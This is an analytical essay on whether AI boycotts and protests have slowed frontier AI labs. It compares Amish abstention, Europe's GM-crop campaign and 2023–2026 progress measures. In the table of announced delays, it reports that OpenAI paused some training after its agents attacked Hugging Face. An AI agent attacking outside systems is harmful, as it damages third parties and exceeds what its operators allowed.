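The investors who cover the labs' losses also care more about future sales, many of them to businesses, than about present ones. Sales forecasts don't include an Amish farmer who has never tried a chatbot, so his abstaining can't lower them. A former heavy user like Whitacre is a real but tiny loss. If refusing AI became common enough to lower the forecasts, investors might well spend less. That would take many millions of people, and an organised boycott would recruit that many faster than asking people to change how they live.

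### Setting an example

Whitacre writes in his letter that the Amish "bear witness" to a life that was normal two centuries ago, and they clearly influenced him. If such examples spread, a small group could have an effect out of proportion to its size.

The Amish are poor evidence that living with little technology persuades others to do the same. Their population has grown by 32 per cent since 2017, but Elizabethtown College attributes nearly all of that growth to families with five or more children on average and to the 85 per cent or more of those children who join the church as adults. Few outsiders join, and the millions of people who have seen the Amish do without cars over the past century have not given up their own.

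The New York Luddites ask for much less, and make it fun, so they may do better. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who joined the march, told 404 Media that a good enough party without screens would "seduce the world". The evidence so far is mixed. A reporter for The Free Press had to register online for the Luddite Conference, one of the festival's events, and found people in the lobby looking at their phones. Some of the enthusiasm is also commercial, as one prominent organiser works for Light, which sells phones without internet access.

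People might find it easier to copy how the Amish decide which technologies to use than to copy how they live. A school or workplace could refuse new AI tools by default, let a few people try each one, and vote every six months on whether to keep it. Roth thinks intentional communities are well placed to have such discussions because their members can talk face to face. If many institutions did this, they would shape how people use AI, but they would slow the labs only if they refused often enough to hurt sales.

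### Somewhere to organise

People who meet every week without phones could also become a political force. Bucky, one of the festival's organisers, argued that crowds filled Tahrir Square in Cairo because a million people lived nearby, and that social media had little to do with it. The Social Science Research Council's *The Luddite Conference on Participatory Futures* describes a conference planned to discuss Silicon Valley's relationship with the Pentagon and what people could do about it. The NYC Off Tech calendar for May included a Tech Workers Coalition event alongside craft afternoons and quiet reading. An organiser began a campaign for president during the festival.

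But the movement has not turned this into a demand that a company or a legislator could accept or refuse. The Free Press's reporter found that nobody at the conference seemed sure what to do next. The organisers' printed manifesto is deliberately vague about what its events should contain, to make them harder to predict and sell. Vagueness suits a festival, but a campaign has to tell people what it wants. By avoiding social media, the organisers also give up the cheapest way to reach strangers, though 15,000 guidebooks is a respectable number for a new group.

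The more completely people withdraw, the less useful they are as organisers, which fits Hirschman's argument that exit can weaken voice. Elizabethtown College notes that the Amish *Ordnung* discourages members from joining public organisations. Whitacre spent years trying to find money for free software developers, and he said he would leave the board of the Open Source Endowment in August. He wanted to rebuild community offline, which may do a lot of good where he lives, but he no longer has a voice inside the industry.

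### Taking refuge

Low-tech living works best at protecting people from harms that come through a screen. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old chicken salesman in Holmes County, uses AI at work but can't lie in bed asking it questions, because he doesn't have it at home. The Skverer rabbis wanted to keep their followers away from heresy, and students in the Luddite clubs want to feel less anxious, and both groups could succeed without any AI lab slowing down.

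The protection is weaker against harms that don't depend on the victim using AI. Roth writes that pollution around Elon Musk's data centre near Memphis is harming the health of a fellow resident's friends and relatives in Tennessee. Customers can also draw a community back into using technology. Ems met an Amish furniture maker who now exchanges emails with his buyers through a fax machine because they moved their ordering online. Hirschman made a similar point about public goods, such as schools or safety. A family can stop using the local schools, but it still has to live among the people they educate.

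Whitacre also values the Amish for preserving a way of life that everyone else may need again. If computer networks failed for a long time, it would help to have 421,200 people who can farm with horses and heat their homes with wood. This benefit would grow as other people came to rely more on AI. But these skills would be no help against an AI that nobody could control, since Holmes County would be in as much danger as San Francisco.

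## European protest against genetically modified crops

Too few people go without AI to affect the companies that make it, but in the late 1990s European campaigners and shoppers shut genetically modified (GM) crops out of most of their continent. GM crops carry genes that scientists have inserted in a laboratory, most often to help the plants survive weedkiller or resist insects. Companies had to notify the authorities before planting a trial outdoors, so researchers could later count the trials before, during and after the protests. There is no similar register of AI experiments.

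### From tomato purée to supermarket bans

In February 1996 Zeneca began selling purée made from GM tomatoes in the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway, with a label that explained the modification, as Chemistry World's *Zeneca brought puree from genetically modified tomatoes onto UK supermarket shelves* (1996) reported. It cost about 18 per cent less than the ordinary purée beside it, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?*, and customers liked it at first.

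The crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease, damaged people's trust in food safety and in those who vouched for it, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015) lists it with later scares over dioxin and foot and mouth disease. Around the time of the BSE crisis, in 1997 and 1998, people in Britain learned that processed foods already contained unlabelled GM soya (Sociology Lens, *If You Plant It, They Will Come*).

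Opposition to GM food rose between 1996 and 1999 in all 16 European countries surveyed. It went from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, but only from 22 to 25 per cent in the Netherlands. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich 2018) gives these figures and describes research by George Gaskell, who found that opposition grew most where newspapers had increased their coverage most, whether or not the coverage was hostile. If that is right, campaigners only had to get people talking about GM food, and BSE (mad cow disease) helped them do so.

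Once one supermarket rejected GM ingredients, others quickly did the same. Iceland, a British chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove them from its own-brand goods. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's followed in March 1999 and formed a buying group with chains in France, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy, according to Farmers Weekly's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999). Tesco and the food manufacturer Unilever gave way soon afterwards.

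Tesco acted after a survey in which one in four shoppers wanted GM products off the shelves (Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM*). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when peers asked how many, the share turned out to be small. Even fewer customers wanted GM food, so a shop lost almost nothing by removing it. Just over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained GM soya or maize, according to The Independent.

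### Why companies stopped planting trials

Supermarkets passed the pressure back to the seed companies through food manufacturers, grain traders and farmers. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compared the British movement, which effectively closed the country's market for GM food, with a similar American one that had negligible impact. They attribute much of the difference to how the food industry was organised and the culture in which it worked.

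Governments also applied pressure. Before the halt, the EU last approved a GM crop for planting in October 1998. In June 1999, ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg agreed to suspend all approvals until the EU had stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing. Most of the supermarkets acted after approvals had stopped, so they can't have started the halt, but they probably made it easier to maintain.

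The halt applied to selling and commercially growing new GM crops. Field trials were still legal with permission from a national authority, but a company had little reason to pay for years of trials on a crop it couldn't sell. The protesters therefore reduced research mostly by removing the market for its results.

The EU lifted the halt in 2004, but Mohorčich reports that it has since approved only one more crop for growing. That crop, a potato called Amflora, was approved in 2010 and soon left the market, and a court annulled its approval in 2013.

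### How many trials Europe lost

In the peer-reviewed *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, Lheureux and Menrad (2004) counted 1,687 trial notifications in the EU's database for 1991 to 2001. The yearly number fell by 76 per cent between 1998 and 2001. Ichim (2020) continued the count to 2018 in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*. The figures for single years before 2003 appear in a *Nature Biotechnology* news article, which GMWatch reposted as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003).

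| Period | New trial notifications in the EU | GM crops grown worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 254 | 28 million hectares |
| 2001 | 61 | 53 million hectares |
| 2002 | About 33 (estimate) | 59 million hectares |
| 2014–2018 | About 10 a year | 180–192 million hectares |

Lheureux and Menrad assumed that companies carried out every trial they notified. The European Commission (2008) warns that notifiers can withdraw a trial and authorities can cancel it, so the true number of trials was probably lower. This would affect the trend only if cancellations became much rarer after 1998, which seems unlikely given how hostile the public was.

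The table omits a partial recovery in trials after the halt ended, before they declined again from 2010. Ichim reports an 89 per cent fall in notifications over the eight years to 2018. If the last of those years had about 10 notifications, the first had about 90, or roughly a third of the 1998 peak.

Ichim also argues that Europeans have become much more relaxed about GM food, since the share worried about GM ingredients fell from 63 per cent in 2005 to 27 per cent in 2019. This is weak evidence that people had warmed to GM crops in particular, because the rank of GM ingredients among food worries barely changed, from seventh of 14 to eighth of 15. Either Europeans became calmer about food in general or the surveyors changed the question.

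### What companies and institutes cancelled

From February to April 2002, the European Commission used questionnaires and interviews to survey researchers at companies of all sizes, universities and public research centres. According to the Commission's summary, printed in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), 39 per cent of all respondents had cancelled research projects on GM organisms in the previous four years. Among private companies the figure was 61 per cent.

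Respondents most often blamed dropped projects on the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. About 22 per cent named legal uncertainty as the main reason, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. As many as a quarter of universities and public institutes had also dropped projects, but they tended to blame a lack of money and doubts about whether the science would work.

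The survey is less informative than the trial counts. Companies routinely cancel research projects, and the Commission had no comparable figure for the United States or for an earlier period. The survey also counts a company that dropped one small project the same as one that closed a laboratory. Respondents had a reason to blame the law, because they wanted the Commission to change it. The general picture is probably still right, because the trial counts fell so steeply.

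### Research that stopped and research that moved

American companies filed notifications for between 900 and 1,100 trials a year while Europe's numbers fell sharply. The two counts are not directly comparable, because an American notification lasts one year and a European one lasted 2.6 years on average. Adjusted for that difference, Europe's 254 notifications in 1998 were equivalent to about 660 American ones, and its 61 in 2001 to about 160.

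Few of those trials can have moved to the United States. Even if the American figure had climbed from the bottom of its range to the top in those years, the extra 200 would have replaced fewer than half of the trials Europe lost. Some went elsewhere, since trials were also increasing in Asia, Africa and South America. But displacement seems to have made up for only part of the loss, and much of the research seems to have stopped. The estimate is rough, partly because one notification can cover several fields.

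Lheureux and Menrad expected large companies, which had notified 65 per cent of the trials, to continue relocating their research, while small ones had already cut back and probably wouldn't return. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) reports that German companies later moved research centres out of the EU, and French researchers took their trials to Britain or Argentina. The last French trial took place in 2013. In Italy, both public and private funding for the research fell to zero.

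European opposition also affected crops grown elsewhere. Mohorčich notes that poor countries that export food worried about losing European customers if they planted GM crops. In the United States, caterers and restaurant chains told farmers they feared campaigns about GM French fries, and farmers stopped growing GM potatoes. American farmers kept planting GM soya and maize, which people mostly eat in processed food or animal products.

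Some public money shifted to safety research. Between 2001 and 2010 the EU spent €200 million on 50 projects about the safety of GM organisms, according to IISD's *EU Commission releases report on EU-funded research on genetically modified crops* (2010).

The European protests did little to slow the spread of GM crops worldwide. The global area planted with them doubled between 1998 and 2002, and in 2018 the EU had 0.06 per cent of the total.

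### Activists who destroyed crops

Some opponents pulled up GM plants. In the 2025 essay *How to eat an idea*, a plant scientist recalls seeing vandalised trials at the British research centre Rothamsted in the late 1990s and mentions recent destruction in Italy. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* describes how 65 activists uprooted a trial of GM vines at a public institute in Colmar, France, in August 2010, even though opponents of GM crops had helped to guide the trial.

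Destroying a crop trial is illegal, and it counts as violence if the definition includes damage to property. It makes research more expensive and less attractive. Ichim lists vandalism among the causes of Europe's decline in trials, and in the Netherlands the fear of protests blocked trials although the government favoured GM crops (*The history of GM crops in Italy*). No one has separated the effect of the destruction from that of petitions, leaflets and lobbying, so AI campaigners who mean to stay within the law can't assume that lawful methods alone would have produced the same decline.

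### How much of the credit protest deserves

Luck helped the protesters a lot. They didn't cause the BSE crisis, the GM products on sale offered shoppers little beyond a small saving, and Green parties that sympathised with them were in government in France and Germany. Some of the later decline in GM crops also had economic causes. Farmers in Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia stopped planting the one GM maize available to them without a ban forcing them to, and Ichim points to lower profits and discouraging paperwork. Trials of crops with better nutrition or other improved qualities became rarer in the United States as well as in Europe, which suggests that such crops were hard to develop anywhere.

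In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates that protest raised the probability of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. For example, if the halt had an 80 per cent chance with the protests, it would have had a 30 to 50 per cent chance without them. Harrison first calculated the effect as if the halt had been certain with the protests, and corrected this after a reader pointed out that an event can happen without having been certain. The estimate is a personal judgement, and Harrison has taken part in AI protests. It seems reasonable, though, given how little the similar American movement achieved without the same scares or political allies.

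### How frontier AI compares

| Feature | GM food in Europe, late 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible product | Tins and packets that shops could label or remove | Chatbots are visible, but training and models inside other software mostly aren't |
| Easy substitute | Ordinary soya, maize and tomatoes | Usually another company's model |
| Number of developers | Several multinationals did most of the trials | About five leading labs |
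| Military interest | Almost none | Contracts with the Pentagon |
| Benefit to the user | Slightly cheaper purée | Enough that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week |
| Buyers between developer and public | A handful of supermarket chains | Few, and some are developers themselves |

The small number of developers is the only feature in the table that favours AI campaigners, and it doesn't help them much. There were also few GM companies, but it was their customers, rather than the companies, that gave in.

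The last row matters most if Schurman and Munro are right about the industry. OpenAI reaches its users without a retailer like Sainsbury's, which sold Zeneca's product to shoppers. App stores and cloud providers are the closest equivalents, but Google runs one of each and also builds frontier models. A business that dropped AI would also give up a tool its rivals still had, whereas a supermarket that dropped GM soya could sell the same products as before.

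Europe also gave up little by rejecting GM crops. According to Lucht, the EU has cleared more than 60 types of GM crop for import as food or animal feed, although shops sell almost no food labelled as GM. Shoppers rejected GM ingredients when they appeared on labels, but farmers kept feeding GM crops to their animals. Frontier AI could follow the same pattern, with customers avoiding products sold as AI while companies use it heavily in ways customers don't see.

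Like AI data centres, GM trials were vulnerable to protest because they occupied land that neighbours could find. Losing a trial harms a developer much less, however, because the trial supports a product that may never reach the market, while a data centre can earn money from the day it opens.

### Railways or refrigerants

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that societies have never held back a general-purpose technology for long. He counts electricity and the printing press as such technologies, and expects AI to spread in the same way. The Ottoman Empire did without the printing press until 1727 but eventually adopted it.

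Harrison replies that the Ottoman example shows restraint can work for a time, even if every technology eventually spreads. He adds that even a short pause in AI development might be vital. Europe's restraint on GM crops has lasted more than two decades, although it is loosening. Britain relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants in 2023, and Italian parties voted unanimously that year to allow trials of them.

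Harrison also thinks Suleyman compares AI with the wrong technologies. Individual inventors developed electricity and the telephone, while a few rich companies and rival governments are developing frontier AI. Harrison instead compares it with technologies that were driven by similar forces and opposed for similar reasons: nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, GM crops, experiments in cooling the climate, and CFCs, the chemicals in old refrigerators and aerosols that damage the ozone layer. Harrison finds that protest had some influence in each case.

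A commenter called Mikhail objected that AI is more like railways than like CFCs. Governments saw railways as essential to keeping up with other countries, so protest had little chance of stopping railways. Mikhail argued that none of Harrison's examples involved companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that politicians saw as uniquely important for competitiveness. He thinks campaigners could learn the wrong lessons from GM crops and do harm.

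Harrison answered that some of the other technologies were also valuable and strategic. Germany's decision in 2010 to let nuclear plants run longer was worth about €73 billion in extra profit to energy companies, and the government reversed it the following year. The reversal is a good example of a government overriding a powerful industry, but it came after the Fukushima disaster. Mikhail has the better numbers on lobbying. Harrison puts American biotech lobbying at more than $140 million from 1998 to 2003, or about $23 million a year. Mikhail cites $957 million for technology in 2023, though only part of it concerned AI.

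The CFC case also supports Mikhail more than Harrison. By Harrison's figures, giving up CFCs would have cost the United States $21 billion and gained it about $3.5 trillion, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country had joined in. Manufacturers were already developing substitutes to sell. Mikhail argues that politicians would see AI that way only if scientists clearly agreed on the danger, and they don't yet.

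GM crops fall between the two. They were valuable to seed companies and American farmers, but Europe could refuse to grow them without falling behind in anything its governments cared much about. AI looks closer to railways, especially in Washington and Beijing.

Another problem is how Harrison chose the cases. All of them are technologies that somebody restrained, so they can't show how often protest fails. A reader worried that the list also leaves out some successes, because a technology that protesters stopped early may look in hindsight as if it was doomed anyway. Both are fair points, and they push the estimate in opposite directions.

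Some readers also think the GM protesters were wrong about the danger, though one argued that AI campaigners could learn from the protesters' tactics without sharing their goals. Mikhail worries that politicians who respond to public fear may restrict the wrong things. He wants governments to allow most AI but prevent anyone, anywhere, from building systems that could kill everyone. The GM campaign achieved nearly the opposite, with one region broadly rejecting GM crops while the rest of the world kept growing them.

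## Whether the pace of frontier AI has changed

Outsiders have to judge AI developers' pace indirectly, because nobody can count AI experiments the way researchers counted GM field trials. They rely on training compute, models' test results, the time between record-setting releases, and the big cloud companies' capital spending.

### Four measures of pace

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Developers rarely publish the number, and in July 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the estimated growth rate, somebody should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by the summer of 2026.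 Either nobody did or nobody disclosed it, so we can't learn much about the campaigns of 2026 from this measure.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures capability by combining the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among earlier kinds of model, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

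METR measures capability by the length of the tasks an AI agent can do. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security. According to METR (2026), the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 197 days since 2019. But METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by April 2026. It last updated the series on 8 May, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found nothing newer on 6 October.

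The time between major releases is easiest to measure by counting only models that set a new record on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 held the record for about a year. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In Epoch AI's data since September 2024, the median time between records is 52 days, ranging from 16 to 104.

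Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has also kept rising. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 per cent on the previous quarter and 84 per cent on a year earlier. All four companies expected to spend more in 2027. Much of this money pays for ordinary cloud services, so capital spending is the least direct of the four measures.

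### Before and after each campaign

The table lists the main campaigns alongside these measures. The yearly rates come from Epoch AI's scores for the record-setting model at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Main campaigns | Best capability score | Other measures | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 – February 2024 | Six-month pause letter; extinction statement | Up 0.3 points in 352 days | Computing power of AI chips sold grew about sixfold a year in 2023 | Slowed at the very top |
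| September 2024 – August 2025 | Protests at OpenAI and DeepMind | 14.8 points a year | Median wait for a record fell to about eight weeks | Sped up |
| August – December 2025 | Hunger strikes; Statement on Superintelligence | 14.7 points a year | Longest task rose from about 2.3 to 4.9 hours | Held |
| December 2025 – June 2026 | QuitGPT; first San Francisco march | 15.0 points a year | Longest task reached about 17 hours; planned cloud spending for 2026 rose | Held |
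| June – 1 September 2026 | July march; employees' letter | No new record for 84 days | Cloud spending rose 22% in the third quarter | Unclear |
| September – November 2026 | Amodei's essay; national walkout; local votes; rallies | Record of 174, on a recalculated scale | Planned cloud spending for 2026 fell slightly | Held or sped up |

Growth slowed most clearly after the pause letter. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's record by only 0.3 points on 29 February 2024, nearly a year after the letter. But OpenAI's rivals were improving quickly that year. Anthropic's best score rose from 119.5 in July 2023 to 126.5 in February 2024, or about 11 points a year. We would expect this if GPT-4 had started far ahead and the others were catching up, but not if there had been a general pause.

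Growth in chip sales also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to roughly 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the 2023 figure to a surge after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both slowdowns have a better explanation than the letter, although a campaigner could point to the timing of either.

The gap in the summer of 2026 is harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June, and no model had beaten it when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September. The best score was then about 2.5 points below the trend line. It had been almost as far below in late March 2025, just before Gemini 2.5 Pro set a new record, so this is within the normal range. If GPT-6 Astra broke the record on its release on 3 September, the gap lasted 86 days, the third longest since September 2024. OpenAI's pause in some of its training may have lengthened the gap. The employees' letter is an unlikely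 cause, because they published it seven weeks after the gap began.

The autumn figures need care because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives Claude Fable 5.2 the November record of 174. Epoch AI holds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at fixed scores, so they can still serve as markers. The best score rose by 20 points in the nearly 14 months between those two models, or about 18 points a year. It rose by 24 in the 15 months after GPT-5, or about 19 a year, though this rate is slightly overstated because the period ends on the day of a jump. So capability grew at about the same speed before and after the hunger strikes, marches, letters and boycott.

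The four companies' combined forecast for 2026 cloud spending rose from more than $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then fell slightly to $720–740 billion in October. The top of the range fell because Microsoft cut $5 billion, which it attributed to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

### When AI does the research

The public figures leave out unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, in a project separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei later promised. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace.

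According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the capabilities index before October 2025, and about 29 a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* puts the ratio between the two rates at 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026, raise the estimate. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed.

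The estimate has weaknesses. The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models to the trend, which may mean that Anthropic was partly catching up. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

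METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute accounts for none of it. Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI is doing more of the company's research and development. Claude led 1 per cent of this work in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work and a person approves the result. The figures are based on ratings of tasks, most of them made by Claude. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59 per cent of the time, while two members of staff rating the same task agreed 35 per cent of the time.

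Other figures are less useful. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold figure implies more than twice the research output per person if the new code is as good as the old, though some colleagues disagree. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive. If their research productivity had risen by anything close to that, the models would be improving much faster than they are.

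A speed-up of this size could hide a successful campaign. Suppose a lab makes 100 units of progress a year and AI tools would double that to 200, but a campaign cuts the 200 by a fifth by depriving the lab of staff and chips. The lab now makes 160 units a year. An outsider sees that progress is 60 per cent faster and concludes that the campaign failed, although the lab would have made 40 more units a year without it.

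### How long a delay would have to be

The normal gaps between releases can also hide a slowdown. A rough test is to count a delay as visible if it makes the wait for a new record longer than 104 days, the longest since September 2024. The typical wait is 52 days, so if every developer delayed its next release equally, the delay would need to exceed 52 days to be visible. A six-week delay across the industry would lengthen a typical wait to 94 days, which would look normal.

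A delay at a single developer is usually harder to see, because rivals can set the record instead. If Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 six weeks late, on 21 July, the best score would have stayed at 161.7 instead of rising to 162.5. That difference would have been too small to detect, because Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the model runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records between September 2024 and June 2026, so a halt at OpenAI would have been much more noticeable. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show what would have happened if OpenAI had released nothing in the first half of 2026 and its rivals' releases had not changed.

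| Date in 2026 | Actual best score | Best score without OpenAI's 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| 5 March | 158.6 | 155.1 |
| 23 April | 161.7 | 155.9 |
| 28 May | 161.7 | 157.7 |
| 9 June | 162.5 | 162.5 |

If OpenAI, the most frequent record-setter, had halted for six months, there would have been no new record for 126 days, from 11 December to 16 April. By late April the best score would have been nearly six points lower, equivalent to about five months of progress. Fable 5's release would then have closed the gap completely, so the effect would have lasted only a few months. In reality, rivals would probably have been slower too, since they learn from OpenAI's models and release their own partly in response.

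A permanently slower pace eventually shows in the scores, but it takes time. Epoch AI publishes a band that should contain the next record-setting model nine times in ten. In December 2026 the lower edge of the band is about 3.7 points below the trend line, or roughly three months of progress. If every developer slowed down from that point, the trend would take this long to drop below the edge:

| Reduction in pace across all developers | Points lost a year | Time until it shows |
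|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | About 2 years 7 months |
| 25% | 3.5 | About a year |
| 50% | 7.1 | About 6 months |

These times are only approximate, because several models in a row below the line would suggest a slowdown sooner, while the band widens further into the future. They are long compared with the duration of the campaigns. If a generation takes six months, Amodei's proposed 60-day wait would cut the pace by at most a quarter, so it could be in force for a year before the effect appeared in the index.

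Many of the campaigns are also too recent to have had a measurable effect. Anthropic's delayed next model would not have come out in 2026 anyway. Most of the data centre capacity that towns and states may delay was due even later. So the 2026 figures can't show whether these delays matter.

The figures show that no campaign before the summer of 2026 caused a lasting, industry-wide slowdown of a quarter or more in public models. A slowdown that large would have left the best score visibly behind. The figures can't rule out a delay of a few weeks, or that a campaign kept growth from being even faster.

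### Delays that developers have announced

Developers sometimes say they have held something back and explain why. They have no general duty to report delays, so there have probably been others that are not publicly known.

| Company | What it held back | Reason it gave | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some of its model training | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Safety |
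| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better protection against theft, and better alignment | Safety |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | It wanted to get better at detecting misuse | Safety |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | $5 billion of planned capital spending | Late deliveries of capacity from other companies | Chips and data centres |

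None of these companies blamed cost or public pressure, but companies have reasons to avoid both, since admitting to a shortage of money worries investors and admitting to pressure invites more of it. Safety is the most flattering reason to give, but it is believable in OpenAI's case because the attack had happened. There is some indirect support for safety as the reason for Anthropic's delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

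Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 doesn't fit any of these types, because he gave no reason for it.

A company can delay releasing its models without slowing its research. The speed-up that METR measured included Anthropic's three unreleased models. If Anthropic keeps new models from the public for several months, Epoch AI's index could flatten in 2027 while the company continues to build stronger ones. Campaigners might then mistake the flat index for a slowdown in development.

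### Slower growth that needs no campaign

The growth in compute may also slow for reasons unrelated to campaigns. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks that runs longer than nine months stop making economic sense, and that frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027, or possibly as late as 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once. But the leading labs have been increasing their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and once they have most of them, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend on how fast factories can make more.

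Money may run short before chips do. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest cloud companies had free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70 per cent from the previous year. With Oracle included, the companies spent $14 billion more in the first nine months of 2026 than their businesses brought in, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reported that 52 per cent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

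A cut in AI spending might come soon after the marches, local votes and calls for pacing, and campaigners would be tempted to claim credit for it. The fund managers, however, are worried about whether the spending will pay off. PYMNTS also surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to reduce their AI budget.
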